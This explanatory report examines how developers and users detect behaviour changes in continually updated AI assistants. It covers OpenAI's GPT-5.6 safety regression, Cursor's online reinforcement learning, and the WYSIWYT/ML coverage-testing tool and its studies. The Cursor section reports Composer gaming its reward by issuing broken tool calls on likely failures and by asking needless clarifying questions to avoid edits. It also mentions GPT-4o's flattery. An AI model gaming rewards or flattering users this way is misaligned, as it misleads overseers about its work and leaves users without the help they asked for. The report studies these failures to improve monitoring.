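*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an August update of ChatGPT's default models, reports a statistically significant decline in safety performance on newer tests that simulate conversations about self-harm. The share of messages that broke OpenAI's safety policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9% for the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversations were deliberately difficult and don't represent normal use. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments, released the update, and said it would investigate the discrepancy between the two results.

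In April 2025, OpenAI had let good online results outweigh testers' doubts, and this time it let them outweigh a failed offline test. This decision is easier to defend because the online experiments looked for harmful replies as well as approval. But conversations about self-harm make up a small share of traffic, so an experiment with few of them could miss a real increase in harmful replies. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these conversations it examined. The August card has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI ran the promised evaluation on that update.

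Testing on typical requests can also find problems that specialised tests miss. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a sample resembling real user traffic to estimate how often the model would produce disallowed content. This sample covers ordinary use better than a set of difficult prompts does, but the test only measures the kinds of content that OpenAI has decided to look for.

OpenAI has partly kept its promise on release notes. In August 2024, it had described one GPT-4o update as "bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it could not yet explain exactly how the answers differed. By March 2026, it was announcing changes as small as fewer teasing phrases at the end of a reply. Most of these short entries list improvements but no known limitations. As promised, users can now choose a style and adjust traits such as warmth. The release notes up to May 2026 don't mention an early test for volunteers.

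GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that decides which model answers a request. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include which answers people prefer and when they switch models. A change in the router can alter the reply to a familiar question even if the underlying models stay the same.

### Cursor trains on live use every few hours

Cursor applied the same idea at a much faster pace. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it with the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained the model on accepted and rejected suggestions. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

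In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

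To increase the reward, Cursor used a policy gradient method. The model tries different actions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s,\theta)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for the state of the user's code, and $a$ for the model's action. $\pi$ is the probability that the model takes that action, $R$ is the reward for it, and $J$ is the average reward. The left-hand side gives the direction in which to adjust the weights.

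The formula works only if the actions come from the version that Cursor is about to adjust. After each adjustment, the existing data comes from an older version, so Cursor has to release the new one to collect fresh data. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took one and a half to two hours. With this method, releasing a version to users is part of training it, and their reactions may be the first human judgements of its behaviour.

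Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes for the same amount of work, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. That helps users who are trying to concentrate, but acceptance rates alone would not show whether Tab was now making too few suggestions in some kinds of code. Jain reports no unintended behaviour.

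Jackson and colleagues report A/B test results for Composer, which Cursor retrained about every five hours. In the test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error. Training probably rewarded something close to how often edits stayed in the code, so that result has some of the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test. The shorter delay is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on interpreting users' reactions.

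Composer also learned to earn better rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. It uses tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor initially discarded any training example that contained a broken tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as bad examples.

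In another case, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, so a user who got one of these questions might have seen nothing wrong. But across all users, the share of replies with edits was falling sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

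Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training. In a simulation, cheating just earns a higher score, but people trying to finish their work object to it, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for programming, where users soon discover that code doesn't run. The argument fails when users like the result, as some did with GPT-4o's flattery. Composer's questions fall between these cases because the problem was visible in the overall figures but hard to recognise in one conversation.

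Reward hacking can also appear in training without live feedback. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes reinforcement learning in conditions that closely imitate the real editor. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2 and still found unexpected reward hacking. User data has also entered training in another way. Cursor says that Grok 4.5, a model it trained with SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how people work with code and coding agents. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November.

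### Detection was slower than reversal

OpenAI's release notes describe two smaller incidents than the GPT-4o and Composer cases. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update meant to improve the length of replies, after automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. In January 2026, it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings because users preferred faster answers, and accidentally shortened it on a third, which is a simple example of leakage.

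| Product | Pace of updates | Who or what revealed the problem | Time until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Five major updates in about a year | Testers had doubts, and users complained after release | Prompt change after about three days, full rollback after about five |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | Not stated | Automated monitoring | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.2 thinking time, 2026 | Occasional adjustments | Not stated | 25 days |
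| Composer, by March 2026 | About every five hours | Monitoring, for the unnecessary questions | Not stated |
| Tab, September 2025 | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | No problem disclosed | Not applicable |

OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o and decide to act, then about a day to restore the old version. The o4-mini case shows that automated monitoring can catch a fault without a public outcry, provided the developer already tracks a relevant signal. OpenAI was counting content flags in June 2025 but had no comparable count of flattering replies in April.

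A fast cycle lets a developer replace a bad version within hours, but it can also hide a gradual change. Suppose each new version of a coding assistant makes 1% fewer edits than the one before, a difference small enough to be mistaken for noise. With a new version every five hours, the assistant would go through about 33 versions in a week, and its editing rate would fall by 28%. Restoring the previous version would then reverse almost none of the decline. The developer would have to compare the assistant with a much older version to see the drop, and correct the reward to prevent another.

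Withdrawing a version becomes harder once people depend on it. OpenAI could withdraw the April update after a few days because few users had grown used to it. When GPT-5 replaced older models that August, many people objected, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that companies should give users at least several months to switch models. That much time is reasonable when the old model works as intended, but it would be far too long when the old model encourages harmful decisions.

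Feedback to Cursor may also become slower. Jackson and colleagues note that users typically responded within an hour of a suggested edit, but expect future agents to work in the background for several hours before anyone checks the result. The feedback should then be more informative, because users will be judging finished work. But Cursor releases a new version every five hours, so it may have replaced the model before the user rejects its work.

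## How does a tool flag predictions that earlier tests do not cover?

A company like OpenAI or Cursor can compare two versions of a model across thousands of users, but someone whose assistant has learned from her alone has only her own judgements, each about a single message. Kulesza and colleagues designed WYSIWYT/ML to make each judgement cover more predictions. The tool finds which of the assistant's current predictions resemble the ones she has tested, shows the rest as untested, and recalculates whenever something changes.

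### The method began with spreadsheets

Most people who write spreadsheet formulas have no training in testing, and their mistakes can be expensive. A cut-and-paste error in a bidding spreadsheet cost the Transalta Corporation 24 million dollars, according to *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006). The original WYSIWYT method puts a red border around each cell that depends on other cells. Users tick a cell when they believe its value is correct, and the border turns bluer as their ticks confirm more of the formula.

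One of their examples is a small spreadsheet that calculates whether an order of pens and paper clips fits an office's budget. The final cell chooses between two branches of a formula, so only one branch produces the answer on the screen. When the user ticks that answer, the border turns only partly blue, because the tick gives no evidence about the other branch. Her tick also counts for the cells that supplied the numbers, and the border around the total for paper clips turns fully blue. If she later edits a formula, the tool finds the connections that the edit could affect and makes the borders less blue to show that she needs to test those connections again.

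Spreadsheet formulas name the cells they use, so a tool can trace the effects of an edit. A learned classifier, which gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, is much harder to trace. Its behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from examples, and a tracing method built for one learning algorithm may not work for another. Groce and colleagues wanted a method that worked with any algorithm, ran fast enough for an email program, and found failures with very few tests. WYSIWYT/ML therefore compares messages instead of tracing code. If two messages are similar and the assistant gives them the same label, the tool treats the assistant's reasoning as the same for both.

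Test cases are easier to find for an assistant than for a spreadsheet. An inbox may already contain thousands of them, so the tool only has to pick good ones, whereas spreadsheet users often have to invent numbers to test with.

### What the user sees

Kulesza and colleagues imagine an ethnographer called Adam, whose assistant has learned to categorise interview transcripts the way he does. His findings may be invalid if the assistant's work is wrong, so he wants to know whether he can rely on it now and whether he still can later. They built a prototype for such users that sorted newsgroup posts into four topics (cars, motorcycles, computers and religion) and listed them one per row, much like an email program.

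The tool has four functions:

- It suggests which predictions to test. A green square next to a post shows its priority, and a stronger green means a higher priority.
- It adds inferred tests. When Adam marks a prediction as right or wrong, the tool copies his verdict to similar posts with the same predicted topic. His own marks are dark and the copies are grey.
- It measures coverage. A bar at the bottom shows how many predictions have a mark of either colour.
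- It monitors coverage over time, by repeating these calculations when Adam tests something or new posts arrive.

Adam can test any post, whether or not the tool suggested it. He can mark it with a tick, a cross, a small tick for "maybe right" or a small cross for "maybe wrong", and he can set it back to untested. If he replaces a wrong topic with the right one, the tool counts two tests, a cross for the old topic and a tick for the new one.

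Several people may share an assistant, for example in a household or a research team. In *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants*, Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues extended the tool to also show other people's tests. A user's own mark replaces the group's mark on the same post, and the group's mark replaces an inferred one. If group members disagree with each other, the more common verdict appears larger.

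### Three rules for choosing what to test

The researchers built three variants of the prototype, each with a different rule for setting priorities.

The assistant estimates a probability for each topic and predicts the most likely one. The tool flags low-confidence predictions by giving the highest testing priority to posts whose predicted topic has a low probability. For example, a post that the assistant considers 40% likely to be about cars and 35% likely to be about motorcycles gets higher priority than one it considers 95% likely to be about cars. A pie chart inside the green square shows the probabilities, and slices of equal size mean that the assistant was very uncertain. This rule needs almost no extra computation because most classifiers already estimate these probabilities.

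**Distance from the training data.** An assistant is more likely to be wrong about a message unlike anything it has learned from. The tool measures the distance between each test post and every training post, averages the distances, and lists the most unusual posts first. It shows the result as a drawing of a fishbowl, which is fuller for more unusual posts. The prototype had 120 training posts and 200 test posts, so it needed 24,000 comparisons. For much larger collections, Groce and colleagues suggest comparing random samples.

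**Few relevant words.** Some words reveal a lot about a post's topic, and a post without them gives the assistant little to work with. The tool finds the 20 most useful words by their *information gain*, which measures how much a word reduces uncertainty about the topic:

$$IG(w) = H(L) - H(L \mid w)$$

$H(L)$ is the uncertainty about the topic before checking for word $w$, and $H(L \mid w)$ is the average uncertainty afterwards. With four equally common topics, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. A word that appears in every post about cars and in no others would reduce it to about 1.19 bits, a gain of 0.81. A word that appears in every post would have a gain of 0. The user sees how many of the 20 words each post contains, with the posts that contain the fewest listed first.

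The three rules can disagree sharply. One post in the collection had the subject "Mission Aviation Fellowship" and asked whether anyone knew what this group did. It came from a newsgroup on Christianity, but the assistant put it under computers. Its priority, where 1 is the highest, was:

| Rule | Priority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.14 | The assistant was very confident in its answer |
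| Distance from the training data | 0.58 | The post was fairly similar to others about computers |
| Few relevant words | 1.00 | The post contained none of the useful words |

This is a surprise failure, a wrong output that the model gave with high confidence. The confidence rule will miss such failures because it directs the user to low-confidence predictions. An otherwise accurate classifier can also estimate confidence poorly. Groce and colleagues suggest combining the rules, perhaps by a weighted average or a vote, which seems sensible because the rules treated this post so differently.

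These rules estimate where the assistant is likely to be wrong. They don't take into account what the user has already judged, except that a post loses its priority once she has tested it. If an update changes a familiar answer and leaves the assistant highly confident in the new one, only a drop in coverage would draw the user's attention to the change.

### How one test covers other predictions

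For one test to cover another prediction, the two messages must be similar enough and the assistant must have given them the same label. The tool measures similarity by the words that messages have in common. It represents each message as a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

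The result is 0 for messages with no words in common and 1 for messages with the same words in the same proportions. If every word counts equally, "invoice March toner" and "invoice April toner" share two of their three words and score about 0.67.

Kulesza and colleagues copy a verdict to messages "scoring above a cosine similarity threshold of 0.05", a value they chose in pilot tests. This threshold is very low if every word counts equally, because two messages of 19 different words each would exceed it if they shared one word. It would be stricter if the tool gave rare words more weight than common ones, but neither paper explains the weighting.

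The 0.05 threshold might also be a distance, where a smaller value means a closer match. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that a "smaller threshold" for disapprovals could reduce the number of false ones. That makes sense for a distance, whereas lowering a similarity threshold would spread disapprovals to more messages. But a cosine distance of 0.05 would require almost identical wording, and it is hard to see how about 55 tests could then have covered 62 further posts in the trial. The threshold therefore seems more likely to be a similarity. Either way, developers who adopt the rule should choose a threshold by testing it on their own data.

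The condition about labels prevents the tool from copying verdicts to predictions they don't apply to. Suppose the assistant files eight similar invoices under "Accounts" and a ninth under "Newsletters". If the owner marks the ninth as wrong, she is rejecting the choice of "Newsletters", which is no reason to doubt the other eight.

Coverage is then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{predictions with a user's test or an inferred test}}{\text{all current predictions}}.$$

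Ticks and crosses count equally towards coverage, so full coverage means that every prediction has a verdict, even if many of the verdicts are "wrong". The tool copies both in the same way, although copied ticks were far more reliable than copied crosses in the trial.

Two limits keep errors in inferred tests from spreading further. The tool copies verdicts only from messages the user judged herself, so one inferred test can't produce another. The assistant also learns only from predictions the user marked as right or maybe right, never from verdicts the tool copied. Otherwise the assistant would train on guesses about its own accuracy, much like the self-judging models in Kongsilp's experiments.

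### The same inbox over time

Groce and colleagues illustrate coverage with ten predictions. Nine have very similar inputs and label A, while the tenth has an input unlike the rest and label B. Testing any one of the nine gives 90% coverage, and testing only the tenth gives 10%. To reach 100%, a user needs to test one of the nine and the tenth.

In the mail assistant's inbox, the nine could be invoices filed under "Accounts" and the tenth a trade-fair invitation filed under "Newsletters". The owner ticks one invoice, which covers the other eight. Overnight the assistant learns from corrections she made elsewhere and moves three of those eight invoices to "Newsletters". A few days later, five messages about patents arrive, unlike anything she has tested.

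| Event | Predictions | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner ticks one invoice | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Retraining moves three invoices to "Newsletters" | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Five messages about patents arrive | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| The owner tests one of the three moved invoices | 15 | 9 | 60% |

After the retraining, the three moved invoices still resemble the one she ticked but no longer have the same label, so her tick doesn't cover them. A tick for the trade-fair invitation wouldn't have covered them either, because it has their new label but different content. The patent messages also lower coverage, because they add predictions that don't resemble any test.

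The owner has to look at the unmarked messages to find out whether the assistant or its mail has changed, because the bar alone doesn't show this. The assistant has changed if they are old messages in new folders, and its input has changed if they are new messages. A history column helps by showing the last two states of each message. There may also be less work left than the percentage suggests. After the last step in the table, 40% of the predictions are still uncovered, but the owner needs only two more tests if the five patent messages resemble each other and went to the same folder, or six if all five are different.

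Coverage can also rise without any new test. If five more ordinary invoices arrive and the assistant files them under "Accounts", the old tick covers them at once, and coverage goes from 60% to 70%. This is by design, since Kulesza and colleagues define a test as covering future cases as well as current ones. But the increase doesn't mean that anyone has checked the new mail.

### What the tool recalculates and what it locks

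Each time the user tests a prediction or new messages arrive, the prototype updates the assistant's predictions, the priorities, the inferred tests and the coverage bar. Testing can change the assistant because a tick becomes training data. The retrained assistant may then move other messages, which changes coverage again.

So many simultaneous changes can be hard to follow. An early version of the prototype also re-sorted the list after each test, so messages sometimes disappeared from view before users could see what their test had done. Kulesza and colleagues made the prototype sort only when the user asks. A message whose priority has just fallen then stays among high-priority messages, which makes its new value stand out.

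The tool never changes a prediction that the user has explicitly approved. Neither paper gives a reason for this rule, but it follows from what a test is. The owner has said that the ticked invoice belongs in "Accounts", and she knows better than the assistant, so moving it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Her approval also applies only to that invoice in that folder, so if the invoice moved, the tool would have no basis for inferring that the other invoices in "Accounts" are right.

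The lock also hides useful evidence. Suppose the retrained assistant would have moved the ticked invoice to "Newsletters" along with the other three. The lock keeps that invoice in "Accounts", so coverage is 60%. But the verdict that covers the five remaining invoices is now about a decision the assistant would no longer make, and without the lock no tested message would cover them. A developer could keep displaying the owner's answer, run the new version on the approved messages in the background, and report any disagreement. Such disagreements would be the strongest evidence the tool could have that an update has changed tested behaviour.

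The spreadsheet method treats old approvals more cautiously. Oregon State University's *Methodology for testing spreadsheets*, a patent on the earlier work, describes a validation mark that can change or disappear if something later raises doubt about the cell's status. That suits a spreadsheet, where editing a formula may make a previously correct cell wrong. The right folder for an old invoice rarely depends on what the assistant has learned since, so the case for keeping the owner's answer is stronger for mail.

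### Why a covered prediction can still be wrong

The tool keeps verdicts after each retraining and applies them to similar messages, as long as the labels match. This conflicts with Groce and colleagues' strict view that a retrained classifier is a new program.

A matching label doesn't guarantee matching reasons. Suppose the assistant again adds up word weights, and files a message under "Accounts" if the total is above 0.5. Delta is a supplier, and words outside this table have a weight of 0:

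| Word | Weight before retraining | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| invoice | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Delta | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| toner | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The message "invoice Delta toner" scores 1.0 before and after the update and stays in "Accounts", where the owner has ticked it. Its label now depends mainly on the supplier's name, "Delta", instead of the word "invoice". The score for "party Delta Friday" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, so that message moves to "Accounts" too. It shares one word in three with the ticked message, which gives a similarity of 0.33, and the tool wrongly marks its new label as right. The update's error therefore increases coverage.

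Groce and colleagues tested part of the assumption that a classifier treats similar messages alike. They added messages that a classifier had mislabelled to its training data, with the right labels, and retrained it. Messages similar to the added ones were more likely to change label than randomly chosen messages, and about twice as likely to change from a wrong label to a right one. They were also less likely to change to a wrong label. This suggests that similar messages tend to change together, which supports grouping them. But the experiment did not measure how often an approval from before retraining is still valid for a similar message afterwards, which is what determines coverage over time.

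Even without an update, similar messages may need different answers. The post about the aviation fellowship resembled posts about computers, so the tool could have treated a tick for one of those as covering it, which would have hidden the error. Fraud is a more serious case, because the more closely a fake invoice imitates a supplier's wording, the more likely the tool is to extend the owner's approval of real invoices to it. For mail where a single mistake could do serious harm, an inferred test is poor evidence, however similar the messages are.

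The user can also be wrong or change her mind. In the experiment by Shinsel and colleagues, groups of six testers marked about eight wrong predictions as right, on average, in sets of nearly 200 posts. In WYSIWYT/ML, one mistaken tick locks in the wrong answer, adds it to the assistant's training data and extends the approval to similar messages.

People's standards may also change as they work. Some pilot testers of the prototype used "maybe wrong" as a reminder to return to a post once they knew the topics better. An ethnographer like Adam may redefine a category halfway through a project, after approving dozens of passages under the old definition. The passages and their labels stay the same, and so does coverage. The tool therefore can't detect that his approvals are out of date, and he would have to remember which ones to withdraw.

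Discarding all verdicts after each update would make the tool nearly useless, because the prototype retrains on the user's ticks and each new tick could invalidate the earlier ones. A less strict safeguard that takes less work would be to ask the user again about one message in each group that an old test covers. In the mail example, the owner would recheck one of the five invoices still in "Accounts". A second tick would give her evidence about the current version, although it wouldn't rule out an error like the one with the party invitation. If she rejects the filing, the tool should stop counting the old tick as coverage for the other four.

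## How well does coverage monitoring work?

WYSIWYT/ML's rules for choosing tests find far more mistakes than random checking does, and people find more mistakes with the tool than without it. But the tool's monitoring function, which is meant to show an owner when her assistant has moved beyond her earlier tests, seems never to have been tried with users. These results also come from studies published between 2011 and 2014 that used small text classifiers, so they can't predict how well a similar tool would work with a current assistant.

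### Simulated tests on three collections

Groce and colleagues first compared the rules without users. They took three collections of text with known labels and used those labels as the oracle:

- 11,293 newsgroup posts in 20 categories, some of which overlap
- 5,485 Reuters news stories in eight categories
- 3,672 emails from one Enron mailbox, in 25 folders that ranged from about ten messages to over 1,000

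The researchers trained two common kinds of classifier, naive Bayes and the support vector machine, on between 100 and 2,000 texts. They used 20 random training sets of each size, which produced 2,400 classifiers in total. Each rule then picked between 5 and 25 texts to test, because few owners would judge more. A rule's score was the share of its tests that exposed a failure.

All three rules beat random selection for every combination of collection and classifier. Low confidence did best in five of the six combinations, and distance from the training data did best in the sixth. Even for the Reuters classifier with the 3.5% failure rate, 63% of the tests picked by low confidence exposed a failure. Ten stories picked this way would have contained about six mistakes, while ten random stories would have had about a 30% chance of containing any.

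The researchers also simulated what people might do without advice, such as testing a typical example of each category. This usually did no better than random selection and was sometimes worse, because even poor classifiers get typical examples right. So an owner who checks a few ordinary invoices learns little about where her mail assistant fails.

A rule could also score well by finding the same fault repeatedly. To check for this, Groce and colleagues kept only one test from each group of similar texts. The share of tests that exposed a failure fell moderately at worst, so the rules were finding a variety of mistakes.

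Tests that are good at finding mistakes make mistakes look more common than they are. Anyone who judged the Reuters classifier by its suggested tests would think it was wrong most of the time, although it was right about 96% of the time. To estimate an error rate, the owner needs a random sample, which the tool doesn't draw. Shinsel and colleagues asked participants to estimate the assistant's accuracy, but their paper doesn't report the estimates.

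### Why the confidence rule misses surprise failures

If the confidence rule selects the 25 least confident predictions from a collection of thousands of texts, it will miss a wrong answer that the assistant rated 95% likely to be right. When Groce and colleagues counted only failures above a certain confidence level and gradually raised that level, the rule soon found none.

Distance can still find such failures because a message can be unusual without being ambiguous. Suppose a message about a patent dispute contains the word "payment", and its other words are all new to the assistant. The assistant may file the message under "Accounts" with high confidence, because "payment" is the only word it can use. But the message is unlike anything in the training data, so the distance rule puts it near the top of the list.

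In three of the six combinations, the distance rule found significantly more surprise failures than random selection at every confidence level from 0.5 to 0.9. It did poorly with naive Bayes on the newsgroup posts. Groce and colleagues suspect that most failures there were posts that could belong to either of two overlapping groups, and so were ambiguous but not unusual. They think distance may be the best single choice when both the number of failures and their difficulty matter. That seems right for an owner who already doubts the assistant's low-confidence answers, since she is less likely to catch confident mistakes on her own.

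### What people found in ten minutes

The user study involved 48 people, most of them students and none studying computer science. Each worked with four versions of the prototype, one for each rule and one without suggestions or inferred tests. For each version, they had ten minutes to look for the classifier's mistakes in a new set of 200 newsgroup posts. The classifier was 85% accurate, so each set contained about 30 mistakes.

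| Version | Mistakes found | Rated helpfulness (of 7) | Perceived success (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 12.2 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Distance from the training data | 10.3 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Few relevant words | 10.0 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| No help | 6.5 | 2.9 | 11.4 |

With the confidence rule, participants found nearly twice as many mistakes as they did without help, but they still missed about 18 of the 30. Participants who tested more posts with the tool found more mistakes, roughly one for every 12 extra tests. Without the tool, there was no clear sign that extra testing uncovered more mistakes.

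The rules differed much less here than in the simulations, perhaps partly because participants could test any post they liked and sometimes misjudged one. Participants felt most successful with the rule that actually helped them find the fewest mistakes.

People using the confidence rule can miss mistakes that the assistant makes with high confidence, such as filing the post about the aviation fellowship under computers. Of the 23 people who had this post in their set while using the relevant-words rule, 19 found the mistake, compared with 9 of 24 using the confidence rule and 11 of 25 using the distance rule. This is a single post, and surprise failures were too rare in sets of 200 for the researchers to test the difference statistically.

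The study can't show how much coverage contributed to these results. All three versions with help offered a coverage bar, suggestions and inferred tests, while the version without help had none. The gain from 6.5 to 12.2 mistakes could have come entirely from the suggestions.

### How often the copied verdicts were right

A participant's 55 or so judgements and the tool's 62 copies together covered 117 of the 200 posts. Two people reached full coverage.

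Kulesza and colleagues later applied the participants' tests to all 1,448 posts from the same topics and dates. The same ten minutes of work covered 623 posts, more than ten times as many as a participant had judged, but the share of posts covered fell from about 59% to 43%. Neither paper on the study reports how many of the copied verdicts in the larger collection were right.

For the sets of 200, the researchers compared each verdict with the newsgroup where the author had posted the message. Copied approvals matched the newsgroup 92% of the time, but approving every post would have been right 85% of the time. The classifier also became about 3% more accurate as participants worked, so a fairer baseline may be closer to 88%.

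About 8% of the copied approvals were wrong, compared with 12% to 15% for blanket approval, so copying did add some information. But with 55 copied approvals per session, the tool marked about four wrong predictions as right. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that users could safely skip posts with a copied approval when looking for mistakes. This is reasonable for newsgroup posts, where a few hidden mistakes do no harm, but it would be bad advice for an assistant that watches over an elderly parent's safety, which is one of the uses they mention.

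Copied disapprovals agreed with the reference only 19% of the time. Since 15% of all predictions were wrong, flagging posts at random would have done almost as well. Participants' own disapprovals were right 77% of the time when they were sure and 43% of the time when they chose "maybe wrong". Participants also used "maybe wrong" as a reminder, but this can't explain why the copies did so poorly, because copies of firm disapprovals were just as unreliable.

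The false alarms took little time to handle, as there were only five or six per session. They affect coverage more seriously, because the bar counts a copied cross as fully as a copied tick. About 52 of the 62 copied verdicts (84%) were right, which is no more accurate than approving everything. A developer building such a tool today should copy only the approvals, which would have reduced coverage in this study by about seven posts.

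The reference labels are imperfect too. The posts dated from 1994, and younger participants may not have recognised some of the people and events in them. A post's author may also have picked a newsgroup that a reasonable reader would not have chosen. So some verdicts counted as wrong may be fair judgements.

### More testers find more, at a falling rate

Shinsel and colleagues tested whether people who share an assistant can divide the work. They recruited another 48 students and gave each ten minutes with four sets of nearly 200 posts. Each participant worked alone on one set. For the other three, the prototype also showed verdicts from one, six or eleven earlier testers. All participants used the confidence rule.

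| Earlier testers | Mistakes found in total | Mistakes left | Combined testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 21.8 | 5.5 | 70 minutes |
| 11 | 24.1 | 4.1 | 120 minutes |

Twelve people together found about twice as many mistakes as one person, but spent twelve times as long. Much of the extra work was repetition. When participants could see the verdicts of eleven others, 87% of their own tests were on posts the group had already judged.

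Having several people judge the same post has some value, because a majority can outvote a careless judgement. A single earlier tester approved 3.1 wrong predictions on average, while groups of six approved 8.2 and groups of eleven 6.9. Shinsel and colleagues suggest that six people covered many more posts than one but seldom judged the same post, so few of their mistakes met with disagreement. They propose that the tool should direct people to posts where earlier testers disagree and away from posts where many agree. Larger groups also found more surprise failures, which partly offsets the weakness of the confidence rule.

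Coverage averaged 51% for people working alone and 89% for those with help from eleven earlier testers. Among participants with little or no help, those who mostly followed the tool's suggestions found more mistakes but had lower coverage than the rest. The suggestions point to unusual posts, and a verdict on an unusual post applies to few others.

Coverage is a poor target because the quickest way to raise it is to approve typical messages, each of which resembles many others. In the simulations, testing typical messages was among the least effective ways to find mistakes. An owner who sees 90% coverage should check which messages she tested before relying on the assistant.

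### Monitoring over time remains untested

Kulesza and colleagues meant the tool for both newly trained assistants and those that have kept learning, but their user study covered only newly trained ones.

During the study, participants' approvals retrained the classifier, and the prototype recalculated coverage as a result. But no new posts arrived, and participants didn't have to notice that a previously reliable assistant had changed. In the experiment with groups, the earlier testers' verdicts stayed fixed. Groce and colleagues acknowledge that their studies cannot properly capture a classifier that keeps changing to suit one person.

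Coverage should fall when an update changes tested behaviour, but the studies don't show how often it falls after a harmful update or when nothing is wrong. An owner who retests after several false alarms may stop looking at the coverage bar. She may also never test the assistant unless asked. Kulesza and colleagues expect people to test when the benefits seem greater than the effort, but they did not study whether people do.

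No trial of the monitoring function seems to have followed, though one may exist among the 54 publications that Scopus, a citation database, lists as citing Groce and colleagues. Kulesza's later work turned towards correcting an assistant's mistakes. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* describes an assistant that explains each prediction and lets the user correct its reasons. Compared with people using a traditional assistant, participants understood this one 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. These results concern how well people correct an assistant and don't show whether they would notice that it had changed.

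Tegen's *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning* mentions a classifier that adapts to a continuous stream of data about people's activities. Its developer tested it on six real datasets, but neither these experiments nor several similar ones on learning from changing data included human factors.

A useful trial would combine the two. Participants could use a mail assistant for several months while the researchers add faults to some of its updates and leave others alone. The researchers would compare each fall in coverage with the true change in the error rate, and record whether the participant noticed. The true error rate is hard to find when only the participant can judge whether the assistant handled her mail correctly. Artificial messages could help because the researchers would know the right answers in advance, as *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021)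 points out for artificial time series. But they would be less suitable for testing how the assistant adapts to one person's habits.

### Tests that become training data are weaker evidence

The owner's approvals are less useful as tests because the prototype also trains on them. If the assistant has learned from 50 approved messages, it will probably file those same 50 correctly next month, even if it misfiles new mail. Machine learning researchers normally keep test examples out of the training data for this reason.

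Training on approvals can also raise coverage. After the owner approves an invoice in "Accounts", a similar message that used to go elsewhere may move there, and the tool then copies her approval to it. The same approval has then changed the prediction and been counted as evidence that the prediction is right.

A simple remedy is to pick some messages at random, ask the owner to judge them, and never train on her answers, but small samples reveal little. An assistant that is wrong 26% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting ten random tests all right. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time has about the same chance of getting 28 all right, and 28 is about half of what participants managed in ten minutes. People who share an assistant could pool their random tests to get a better estimate, but they would need to collect new ones after each update.

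## How can untested behaviour be flagged when an assistant writes free text?

Suppose the mail assistant now also drafts replies. WYSIWYT/ML extends a verdict to similar messages that received the same label, but a draft has no label. When a supplier asks about an unpaid invoice, the assistant may write "We'll pay on Friday" in one run and "You'll have the money by the end of the week" in the next. The owner would accept either, but a program that compares wording finds little in common between them and closely matches the first with "We won't pay on Friday".

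Inputs have also grown. A draft may depend on twenty earlier messages, an attached contract and the assistant's stored notes. When an assistant books a trip, each action depends on the result of the previous one. Two such inputs rarely match exactly, so a tool that compares them has to ignore some differences, and one of those may determine the right reply.

Similar requests can need different replies. If the owner has approved one supplier's invoice but disputes another's, the assistant should promise payment only to the first supplier. A tool may therefore have to compare more than the text, such as whether the assistant promised a payment, refused one or asked the owner first.

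### Comparing texts by meaning

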